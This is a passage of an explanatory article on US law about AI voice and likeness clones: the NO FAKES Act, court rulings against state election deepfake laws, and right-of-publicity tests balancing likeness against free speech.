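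Anyone who displays, distributes or otherwise makes a replica available to the public without the right holder's authorisation can be liable. So can anyone who supplies a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified" person, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that. Except under the special rules for online platforms, the defendant must know that the replica is unauthorised or willfully avoid knowing. Exclusions protect news reports, documentaries, satire and other commentary, though opponents doubt that they protect enough.

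These terms answer one question that the Lovo decision left open. Training a model on someone's recordings is neither of the two acts, so it would not violate the bill on its own. Nor would a company violate it by cloning a narrator's voice and keeping the result on its own servers, until it publishes something or sells access. The bill may also not cover a fraudster who phones one grandmother in her grandson's voice, because the call does not obviously make the replica available to the public. A company like Lovo would argue that the name "Kyle Snow" did not specifically identify Paul Lehrman, so only the clips it published, and not the tool itself, could make it liable.

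The committee also exempted defendants from liability for publishing a replica if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. Developers of synthetic voices have good reason to want this limit, since almost any plausible voice will sound like somebody. However, an unknown person may have to prove copying where a celebrity would not.

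### What a licence can give away

A licence to replicate a living person is valid for no more than ten years. It must be in writing, have the person's signature, and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For children the maximum is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns eighteen. A union agreement that addresses digital replicas can replace these rules with its own terms.

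The rules would help in Helen's case. A publisher's clause that claimed all rights in her voice, in any technology, would probably be too vague to license a clone and would last too long. But the bill applies to conduct under a licence or contract only if the parties signed it after enactment. A blanket release from 2015 would therefore protect its holder from federal liability, so performers with the oldest and broadest contracts would get the least help.

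Civil-liberties critics think the licensing rules could leave people worse off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other organisations in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. EFF's *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News* quotes the letter's warning that signing a film extra's paperwork, or clicking to accept a website's terms, might give someone else the rights to a person's face and voice for years, "with federal enforcement behind it."

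Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had made the argument in more detail about the 2025 version, in The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025). She doubted that courts would read "reasonably specific" strictly enough. If a licence for use "in audio-visual works" meets that standard, she wrote, the requirement is essentially useless, and a person could find their replica in pornography they had no idea they had authorised. She objected that an "authorized representative" could sign without the person's knowledge, a particular danger for young athletes, models and singers with overreaching management contracts. She also pointed out that replicas made during the ten-year term could stay in use afterwards, which weakens the limit.

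Meredith Rose, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, described to S&P Global (2026) how this might happen to someone who isn't a celebrity. A person uses a photo-editing app with AI features, a competitor buys the app for its likeness rights, and Amazon may then make deepfakes of that user. Rose added that a debt collector or a bankruptcy court could take a person's likeness rights.

The sponsors, Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, had already addressed part of this criticism in a substitute text. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) removed the agent's power to sign for a living adult and barred transfer through bankruptcy or debt collection. Both changes are in the reported bill. Coons also argues more broadly that the bill exists to secure consent. He told the committee that every American should be able to decide how their voice and likeness are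 used, and he called the text a "real compromise", according to Roll Call.

A user could still grant a licence with a click. The bill requires a signature but not an ink one, and under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 courts may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic. A click can therefore count if the person means to sign. Elsewhere, the bill demands a physical signature, witnessed by a notary, from a user who wants a deleted upload restored, so its drafters knew how to require more than a click. The bill's text also does not prevent a buyer from acquiring an app company together with the licences its users have granted. An exclusive licence of the whole right would give that buyer most of what an owner would have for up to ten years.

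The bill compares better with existing law than the letter suggests. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent but sets no maximum term, so a sweeping release can already bind a person there permanently. Under the bill, the same release would need a description of uses and would lapse after ten years. The strongest part of Rothman's objection concerns finished works. A film made in the ninth year can still be shown in the twentieth, which studios need, but so can an advertisement that the person has come to hate. Her proposed remedies, a separate description for each use and a lawyer for the person signing, would directly address consent given by a click. They would also make it much harder to sell cheap consumer products that clone a user's own voice at the user's request.

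### Remedies and the effect on state law

An individual who violates the right would owe $5,000 for each work that contains the replica, and a company would owe $25,000 per work, except that online services have a separate scale. If the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits came to more, the defendant would owe that sum instead. A company that isn't an online service would therefore owe at least $75,000 for three cloned-voice advertisements. A court could also issue an injunction and add punitive damages for willful violations.

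For people of modest means, the rule on legal fees may matter more than any of those figures. A winning plaintiff is entitled to reasonable attorney's fees, while a winning defendant gets them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. The teacher whose colleague made one recording would be suing over $5,000, and few lawyers would take the case without that rule. Plaintiffs also have three years to sue after they discovered the violation, or should have discovered it, whereas New York allows only one year from first publication.

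The bill is less clear than Washington's statute about whether plaintiffs can recover for distress. "Actual damages" might include it, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court read the same phrase in another federal statute to exclude mental distress. Because courts interpret the government's liability narrowly and *Cooper* was a suit against the government, a judge could decide that its reading doesn't apply here. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the bill.

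The bill would leave some state laws in place. It would preempt, meaning override, state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas "in an expressive work". But claims under state statutes or judge-made law "regarding a digital replica" would survive if they existed on 2 January 2025, as would older claims against suppliers of cloning tools. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would remain.

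The NO FAKES Act would not preempt state statutes on election-related replicas, whenever they were passed, because it makes an exception for them and for statutes on sexually explicit replicas. Most election deepfake laws probably would not need the exception, since a prosecution or a fine for an unlabelled advertisement is not a claim "for the protection of an individual's voice and visual likeness rights". The exception matters for the states that let a candidate sue. The Act would leave the election laws in place but would not revive those that courts have blocked on constitutional grounds.

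Washington's position is much harder to work out. Its Personality Rights Act is older than the cutoff, but the provision on forged digital likenesses dates from 2026. Rothman asked in 2025 what would happen when a state amended a long-standing statute after the cutoff, and the reported text does not resolve the question. Arkansas, Montana and Utah, which legislated in 2025, have the same problem. The bill also does not define "expressive work". A film presumably counts and a toothpaste commercial presumably does not, but a fake recording of a teacher's rant could be argued either way.

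The Regulatory Review essay also criticises the cutoff as unfair and possibly unconstitutional, because it leaves more authority with states that acted early, such as California and Tennessee. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects instead that so much state law survives that the bill fails to provide the single national rule the group wants. The overlap is mostly an advantage for people fighting a clone. A Tennessee singer, for example, could plead both the federal right and the ELVIS Act.

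### Where the bill stands

Sponsors released a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023 and introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 that did not pass (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Coons introduced the current Senate version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. By then its supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the record industry, and OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok, whose products make or carry many of the replicas at issue.

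The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Four senators, the Democrat Alex Padilla and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, recorded concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee reported the amended text on 24 June, and the bill went on the Senate calendar. Meanwhile, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would have combined the bill with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws.

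On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he questioned whether the AI images President Trump posts, or satire from *The Onion*, might break the law, and that he was willing to keep working on the text. Coons replied that the bill had already gone through hearings and committee amendment and was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

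The House has done less. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 8915, on the same day as the Senate version, with nine co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. Three months later the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that referral as the last action. As of December 2026, the NO FAKES Act is still a bill. It will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

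## Why have courts blocked election deepfake laws?

The NO FAKES Act would leave state election deepfake laws in place, but federal judges have blocked three of them, in whole or in part. John Mendez ruled against California's law in 2024 and again in 2025. Shanlyn Park ruled against Hawaii's in January 2026, and Susan Watters ruled against Montana's in September 2026. All three judges agreed that a state has a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but found that the laws singled out speech by its subject and restricted more of it than the states could justify. Minnesota's law is still enforceable because its challengers have so far lost on procedural grounds.

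### A parody and the law that followed it

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. It played the vice-president's campaign ad with new audio, in which an AI clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted it that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. He signed two bills on deceptive election media on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. Judge Mendez recounts these events in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

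One of the bills, AB 2655, put duties on online platforms. The other, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing election communications that contained "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The law covered media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered false depictions of officials, ballots and voting machines that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

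These rules applied for 120 days before an election and, except for depictions of candidates, for 60 days after it. Anyone who received the material could sue the distributor for damages. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label.

Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order granted to challengers who will probably win. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert then joined the case. On 29 August 2025, Mendez ruled for all three challengers in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

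### Why AB 2839 faced the hardest test

California agreed that strict scrutiny applied because AB 2839 was content-based and restricted political speech. Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that could hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a child would have been lawful, even if it won as many votes as a fake bribe confession would lose. The law also treated speakers differently. For example, candidates could publish labeled fakes of themselves, and broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages.

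The finding of viewpoint discrimination was enough to invalidate all of AB 2839, even though the law had some constitutional applications, such as a lawsuit over a defamatory fake. California relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges in facial challenges to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. Mendez answered with *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a law's permissible uses save it from a finding of viewpoint discrimination. He added that the law would fail the *Moody* comparison anyway because it covered so much protected speech.

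The state could also have saved AB 2839 by showing that it restricted only speech the First Amendment has never protected, and its lawyers compared the law to those on defamation and fraud. But defamation law compensates people whom a false statement has harmed, while AB 2839 applied to content that was only likely to cause harm, including harm to "electoral prospects", which is hard to measure. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured as a result, and AB 2839 required neither.

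Mendez thought the biggest difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. If a fake video shows a candidate confessing to a bribe, the candidate can sue for defamation. Under AB 2839, anyone who received the video could also sue, including the candidate's rivals, and they could sue people who had only reposted it. Mendez wrote that this let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar".

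He had gone further in 2024, writing that the First Amendment protects even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). That is too broad, because *Sullivan* bars claims for libel of the government itself but still lets an official win damages for a defamatory lie that the speaker knew was false. The final order does not cite *Sullivan*, and its narrower reasoning is easier to defend.

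### The evidence of deception

In California, Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections. The legislature had cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged people not to vote. The state's expert witness cited research showing that deepfakes can affect how people vote and whether they trust the outcome, and that the resulting confusion can keep some from voting.

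In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Park describes similar evidence. Experts for the state cited studies finding that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media and lead people to dismiss genuine evidence. Park found a compelling interest, though she noted that the record did not show whether legislators had considered any real example of a deepfake affecting an election. She also found no explicit support for their claim that deepfakes lead to election violence.

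This evidence is mostly about what deepfakes can do, and neither order cites a measured change in an election result. A well-supported risk was enough for the first half of strict scrutiny, but the second half requires the state to show that less restrictive measures would not work.

California could not show that the alternatives to its law would fail. Mendez pointed to existing remedies such as defamation and the privacy torts, to narrower bans, and to fact-checking and public education. The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to correct them. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and to Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot, as fact-checking tools that already work at scale. Mendez sided with the challengers because the state had the burden of proof, and showing that its method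 was easier did not prove that it was necessary.

This is the least convincing part of his ruling. Wide use of a tool doesn't show that its corrections reach voters in time, and Community Notes can't be attached to phone calls like those in New Hampshire. Still, the burden was on California, which had not shown that it had tried or studied the alternatives.

Park had better evidence on this point. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with more media literacy and political knowledge are better at spotting deepfakes. The expert objected mainly that teaching these skills would cost more than a ban, but Park rejected that argument because the Supreme Court does not let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency.

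### Why a label did not save the laws

A label lets viewers see a video and learn that it is fake, but the one AB 2839 required for parody would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. The law let creators of parody avoid liability by stating that the work had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. On a video, this notice had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text.

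The size of the required label was only part of the problem. Making people add a message to their own speech is compelled speech, and the Ninth Circuit had held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that strict scrutiny applies even to a purely factual disclosure if the speech is not commercial. California asked for exacting scrutiny, a somewhat easier test that courts use for campaign-finance rules, such as requirements that an advertisement name its funders. Mendez refused because satire is creative work that the label would change, and he wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke".

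The claim that a short notice ruins the joke is a little too strong, since Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in his own title. But he had chosen that notice himself, and it did not cover the picture.

In 2024 Mendez wrote that labelling rules could be constitutional if they were narrowly tailored, and he left one in force. It was AB 2839's requirement that audio without pictures carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. He thought this reasonable then, but in 2025 he struck it down with the rest of the law because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. He also rejected California's offer to drop the type-size rule. Without the main ban, the law would have required labels on jokes but not on serious fakes.

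Many of the 28 states with labelling laws could avoid that last objection by requiring a notice on every deceptive election fake, including jokes. The compelled-speech objection is harder to avoid, at least in the western states, where *X Corp. v. Bonta* binds the lower courts. A law requiring a brief notice on a campaign's paid advertisements probably has the best chance of surviving, because such a notice most resembles the campaign-finance disclosures that courts already accept. Mendez did not rule on that kind of notice because Kohls's video was not an actual advertisement.

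### Vagueness and the undecided video

Mendez also held that AB 2839 was too vague, because nobody could know in advance what it prohibited. The same fake can help or harm a candidate, depending on the viewer. He gave the example of an AI-generated video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else, so its creator would have to guess whether they were liable.

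The state's lawyers had the same difficulty. In 2024 they wrote that a voter who came across the Harris video, which had prompted AB 2839, could have thought it was real. When Mendez asked at the August 2025 hearing whether the law covered the video, they would not take a position.

### Hawaii: criminal penalties for "any communication"

Hawaii's Act 191 was one of the broadest of these laws. It prohibited people from distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people voted. It applied from early February of each election year until the general election, about nine months. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, a second within five years was a misdemeanour, and an offence committed with intent to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The people depicted could sue for damages, and so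 could any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived.

The Babylon Bee sued together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels", but held off because she refused to add a label and feared liability.

The state argued that neither challenger risked prosecution because the law did not apply to satire, which a reasonable viewer does not believe. Park noted that Act 191 had no exception for satire, that readers had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, and that fact-checkers had examined them. Hawaii had also never promised not to prosecute. The challengers' fear of prosecution was therefore reasonable, and people who stay silent out of such fear can challenge a law without breaking it first.

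Park then held that Act 191 was overbroad. The Act covered only "advertisements", but it defined these as any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and supports or opposes it. It applied to media made with "digital technology", a term it did not define and that might include even a trivial edit to a photograph. Distribution meant conveying information "by any means", and the state's lawyer conceded at the hearing that this included a private message seen by one person. A resident who sent a friend an edited picture of the governor could in theory have faced prosecution.

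The recklessness standard also made Act 191 vague. Speakers had to estimate the risk that a post would change someone's vote, and prosecutors had to make their own estimate, which left room for them to favour one party.

Unlike California's law, Hawaii's covered flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the text. She expected the law to discriminate in practice, because no candidate would sue over a fake that won votes. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to defamation law, where nobody sues over praise. But together the two rulings leave legislators with a difficult choice between covering only damaging fakes, which discriminates by viewpoint, and covering all fakes that might affect a vote, which restricts far more protected speech.

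Park permanently blocked Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to take effect again for the midterm elections. Hawaii decided not to appeal, according to *Case closed* (2026), a press release from Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group that represented the challengers. The group's case page, *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, reports that the state settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in legal fees.

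### Montana: the flyers

The Montana case involved paper flyers. They were mailed by Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee whose treasurer is Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator. The committee had altered pictures of state politicians to show them holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Jennifer Carlson, a Republican state representative and one of the targets, complained that the committee meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters.

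Montana's 2025 law applies in the 60 days before voting. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it prohibits ads with AI-generated content that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, unless the ads carry a disclaimer. It exempts satire and parody.

Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's commissioner of political practices, Christopher Gallus, opened an investigation. The committee sued in May 2026. On 20 August, the day before the judge was to hear arguments, Gallus dismissed the complaints on the grounds that the flyers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

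Watters went ahead with the case despite the dismissal, because the committee planned more advertisements for the general election and had reason to expect more complaints. On 16 September she found that the law probably violates the First Amendment. According to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint and is not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections.

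The flyers show why an exemption for satire offers less protection than it seems to. The committee won its exemption only after a state investigation that lasted about four months and ran through the June primary. An official also had to decide whether the flyers were funny or outlandish enough to qualify. A picture of a politician holding a pride flag is not obviously a joke, and a voter who thought it was real would have been deceived about something that matters in a Republican primary.

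Watters protected only the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) that federal judges should generally give relief only to the parties before them. Montana could therefore still enforce the law against everyone else during the November campaign.

Mendez's final order has the same limit. It bars state officials from enforcing California's AB 2839 only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert, although Axios counts the law as permanently blocked. Park's order against Hawaii's officials has no such limit. Mendez's order also may not stop a private recipient of a fake from suing its distributor, although the defendant could cite his finding that the whole law is unconstitutional.

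All three rulings come from trial judges, so they do not bind other courts. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind judges in California, Hawaii and Montana. California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the legal group that represents Kohls. MediaPost's *California To Court* describes the appeal as an attempt to revive AB 2655, the law on platforms. If the state is appealing only on that law, the Ninth Circuit may decide the case without ruling on AB 2839.

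### Minnesota: a law that nobody has yet managed to test

Minnesota passed its law in 2023 and strengthened it in 2024. The law makes it a crime to distribute a realistic deepfake of a candidate without consent and with intent to injure the candidate or influence an election. It applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election. A candidate convicted under it can be disqualified from office. It has no exception for parody.

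Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged Minnesota's law in September 2024. One of the state's experts, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, submitted a declaration arguing that counter-speech cannot defeat deepfakes. It cited an academic article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, which made up the reference, and the judge excluded the whole declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

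The challengers still lost. In January 2025 the judge held that Kohls had no standing because he could not show that the law threatened him. He had labelled his videos as parody, so the law did not cover them. Franson had standing because she had shared Musk's unlabelled repost of the Harris video, but she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months to ask for an injunction.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, agreed on 9 February 2026. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Franson's delay undercut the urgency that normally justifies a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). He did not need to decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The court later refused to rehear the case, and the trial court has put it on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit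 by X Corp., Musk's social media company.

X's lawsuit has also stalled. In July 2025 the judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, and let only the Section 230 claim proceed, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. In December Judge Laura Provinzino held that X had no standing to bring that claim, because the law punishes people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election and X had presented itself as indifferent to its users' motives, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since amended its complaint, and Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks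 Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

Minnesota's victories therefore give little indication of whether such a law is constitutional, and an older case in the same appeals court favours the challengers. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie knowingly or recklessly about a ballot question. It struck the law down, partly because opponents could answer the lie themselves. The state can argue that a realistic forgery is harder to answer than a false claim in a leaflet, but losing Hancock's declaration weakened that argument.

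### The best case for these laws

California's strongest argument was that AB 2839 restricted only forged records. Anyone could still write that a candidate had taken a bribe, draw a cartoon about it or perform a sketch. Voters know to be wary of accusations from a candidate's rival, but a recording seems to settle the matter. The challengers to Hawaii's law argued, through their own expert, that written misinformation is also convincing and spreads quickly. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer California's argument, because few people treat a written rumour as proof the way they treat a recording.

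The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) supported California by comparing deepfakes of candidates to the impersonation of government officials and the misappropriation of a person's likeness, which states already prohibit under laws that most people accept. Mendez noted, however, that the group conceded in its brief that "AB 2839 sweeps more broadly". The impersonation and likeness laws do not depend on whether the imitation harms someone's electoral prospects, and a likeness claim belongs to the person imitated, so strangers cannot bring it.

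Timing may be the best argument for election deepfake laws, and it draws partly on a passage that Mendez quoted against the law in 2024. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis, who had written *The Right to Privacy* with Samuel Warren, argued that the remedy for false speech is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. A fake that appears the night before an election may leave no time. The Supreme Court has never read that condition as general permission to ban late lies, but the condition gives a state a principled reason to treat the final days of a campaign differently.

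None of the three blocked laws was limited to those days. California's applied for four months before an election and in some cases two months after it, Hawaii's for about nine months, and Montana's for 60 days. For most of that time a candidate could hold a press conference and publish the original footage.

Mendez suggested a narrow ban on lies that interfere with voting as an alternative. That ban would probably cover the New Hampshire calls, which told people not to vote. It probably would not cover the fake bribe confession, and under his reasoning the candidate would have to rely on an ordinary lawsuit.

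## How do courts weigh a likeness right against free speech?

One reason Judge Mendez gave for striking down AB 2839 was that people harmed by deepfakes could already sue under narrower laws, such as the privacy torts. But those laws restrict speech too, and the Supreme Court has ruled directly on the conflict between likeness rights and free speech only once, in 1977. Since then, state and federal courts have devised several tests, and they often disagree.

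### The human cannonball

Hugo Zacchini performed at an Ohio county fair in 1972. A cannon fired him into a net about 200 feet away, and the whole act took about 15 seconds. He asked a television reporter not to film it, but the reporter came back the next day and filmed all of it. The station showed the clip on the evening news with friendly commentary. Zacchini sued for the value of his performance under Ohio's right of publicity.

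The Supreme Court ruled for the performer by five votes to four in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). The majority reasoned that broadcasting his act threatened his living, because people who could watch it at home had less reason to pay to see it. It compared Ohio's law to patent and copyright, which reward people for making things the public wants. It also noted that Zacchini wanted payment, not a ban on the broadcast. Three of the dissenters would have protected any station that showed such a clip in an ordinary news programme, unless the news was a pretext for commercial exploitation.

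The *Zacchini* majority decided only that a broadcaster may not show a performer's entire act without consent, and it declined to say where the line falls in other cases. Most people who sue over their likeness have no "entire act". Post and Rothman observe that the phrase makes sense for a performance but is almost meaningless for a face on a T-shirt. A federal judge in Maryland nevertheless soon cited *Zacchini* as proof that the First Amendment never protects the commercial use of someone's name or likeness. In a 1996 case about parody baseball cards, the Tenth Circuit instead called *Zacchini* "a red herring" because it concerned the value of a performance and not of an identity. Post and Rothman counted about 18 published decisions on the right of publicity from the 1970s and 112 from the 2010s.

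*Zacchini* partly applies to AI clones. If a new song made with a clone of a singer's voice draws listeners away from the singer, the harm resembles Zacchini's lost ticket sales. But the person who made the clone has not broadcast an act the singer performed.

### Advertisements, merchandise and works of expression

Courts agree most about advertising, where the person shown usually wins because commercial speech gets less protection, as the baseball pitcher Don Newcombe did over a drawing in a beer advertisement. The Ninth Circuit even let the game-show hostess Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement with a robot that brought her to mind.

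News reports, books and films are at the other end. They have full First Amendment protection even though publishers and studios sell them for profit, and people who bring likeness claims over them usually lose.

Posters, greeting cards and video games fall somewhere between the two, and the results are hard to reconcile. In 1981 a New York court let the model Christie Brinkley sue over a mass-produced poster of a photograph she had agreed to pose for. In 2006 another New York court rejected a claim by a man whom an art photographer had photographed on the street without his knowledge. The photographer was selling the prints for $20,000 to $30,000, but the court reasoned that photography is art.

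### Transformative use

In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court based a general rule on copyright law's idea of transformative use. Under this rule, the First Amendment protects a work that adds enough new expression to become more than a likeness. A judge has to decide whether the celebrity is one of the work's "raw materials" or its "very sum and substance". Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, in charcoal and sold the drawing as lithographs and on T-shirts without a licence. He lost because his drawing added little beyond a skilful likeness. The court said that a realistic picture could still be protected because of its context, as Andy Warhol's portraits of celebrities were, and that a work is generally protected if its value comes mainly from something other than the celebrity's fame.

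Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court protected a comic book with two half-human, half-worm villains called the Autumn brothers. The villains were recognisably based on the rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, but the court held that the artists had turned them into something new.

Federal judges then applied the test to video games. Electronic Arts, a games company, sold college football games in which the players had no names but matched real athletes in position, build and shirt number. Former quarterbacks Ryan Hart of Rutgers and Sam Keller of Arizona State sued. In 2013 the Third Circuit ruled for Hart and the Ninth Circuit for Keller. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the game recreated Keller "in the very setting in which he has achieved renown". In each case, a dissenting judge would have considered the game as a whole, in which any one player was a small part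 alongside the stadiums, commentary and thousands of possible matches.

Judges disagree about whether the work or the likeness itself has to change. The test in *Comedy III* refers to the work, and a video game contains plenty of original work. The majorities in *Hart* and *Keller* looked at the likeness, and Electronic Arts had tried to make the players as lifelike as it could. On that reading, realism counts against the defendant. In 2003 the Sixth Circuit, which claimed to apply the same test among others, protected a realistic print of Tiger Woods winning the Masters golf tournament. Post and Rothman doubt that this decision can be reconciled with the ruling against Saderup in *Comedy III*.

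The choice of legal claim can also decide the case. The former football star Jim Brown sued over another Electronic Arts game under federal trademark law, and the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected the company. The same court later let other players sue over the same game under the right of publicity. Brown sued again in state court under that right and received $600,000 to end the case.

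Game makers do better in court when they change the person they depict. In September 2020 the Third Circuit held that developers may base characters partly on real people, according to a headline on Reason's *Right of Publicity* page. The plaintiff, a former wrestler, recognised himself in a soldier in *Gears of War*, a game about a war against monsters on an invented planet.

### Predominant use and Volokh's objection

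Missouri's Supreme Court chose another test in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). Todd McFarlane, creator of the comic book *Spawn*, had named a mafia boss in it Antonio "Tony Twist" Twistelli after Tony Twist, a professional hockey player known for fighting. The character did not look like Twist or play hockey. A jury awarded Twist $24.5 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. The Supreme Court agreed that a new trial was needed but rejected McFarlane's free-speech defence, reasoning that the name had little literary value compared with its commercial value and had become "predominantly a ploy to sell comic books". A second jury awarded Twist $15 million.

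The law professor Eugene Volokh asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear *McFarlane v. Twist*, a case about a comic book, on behalf of Michael Crichton, Elmore Leonard, Larry David and other writers. The Court refused. *Amicus Brief of Michael Crichton et al. in McFarlane v. Twist* (Volokh, 2004) argues that the issue affects writers more broadly, because they routinely borrow famous names, as Aldous Huxley did for Bernard Marx and Benito Hoover in *Brave New World*. Volokh writes that "Freedom of speech that requires another's permission is not freedom," and that a writer who must ask permission can expect the celebrity to demand a more flattering portrait.

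He had two objections to the test itself. First, he argued that jurors cannot weigh the literary value of a single name against its commercial value. Even obscenity law, the one area where courts do judge literary merit, makes them consider the work as a whole. Second, he argued that literary and commercial motives are inseparable, since professional writers create in order to sell. Most celebrity biographies would fail the test for the same reason, because publishers choose the subjects for their fame. *Freedom of Speech and the Right of Publicity* (Volokh, 2003) also criticised California's test.

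Volokh's defense does not cover an AI clone passed off as a genuine recording. He defended uses that are "clearly fictional", which make no false statement of fact, and he accepted that an author can still be liable for defamation or false light. One of his examples was *Forrest Gump* (1994), whose hero meets Lyndon Johnson and John Lennon. The filmmakers altered archive footage to make those scenes, an early and laborious form of cloning, but viewers did not take them for history.

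Federal courts have not followed Missouri's test even when applying Missouri law. In 2007 the Eighth Circuit considered whether a fantasy-baseball company could use players' names and statistics without a licence. It weighed the public value of the information against the likely harm to the players and ruled for the company, partly because the players earned enough from baseball to keep playing.

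### Sarver v. Chartier

Sergeant Jeffrey Sarver led a bomb-disposal team in Iraq. In December 2004 the journalist Mark Boal joined his unit for *Playboy*, followed him on and off duty, and later interviewed him in Wisconsin. *Playboy* published the article in 2005 with two photographs of Sarver. He said he had never agreed to the use of his name and likeness, and had tried to have passages removed before *Reader's Digest* ran a shorter version. Boal then wrote the screenplay for *The Hurt Locker*, which was released in June 2009 and won several Oscars. Sarver believed that its hero, Will James, was based on him. In 2010 he sued the filmmakers for violating his right of publicity, and for defamation and false light, among other claims.

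The filmmakers used a California statute that lets a court dismiss a weak lawsuit early if it targets speech on a public issue. Shortly before the hearing, the trial judge circulated a draft ruling that would have let the publicity claim proceed. In the final ruling, the judge dismissed the claim, finding that the screenplay and direction had transformed whatever the film took from Sarver.

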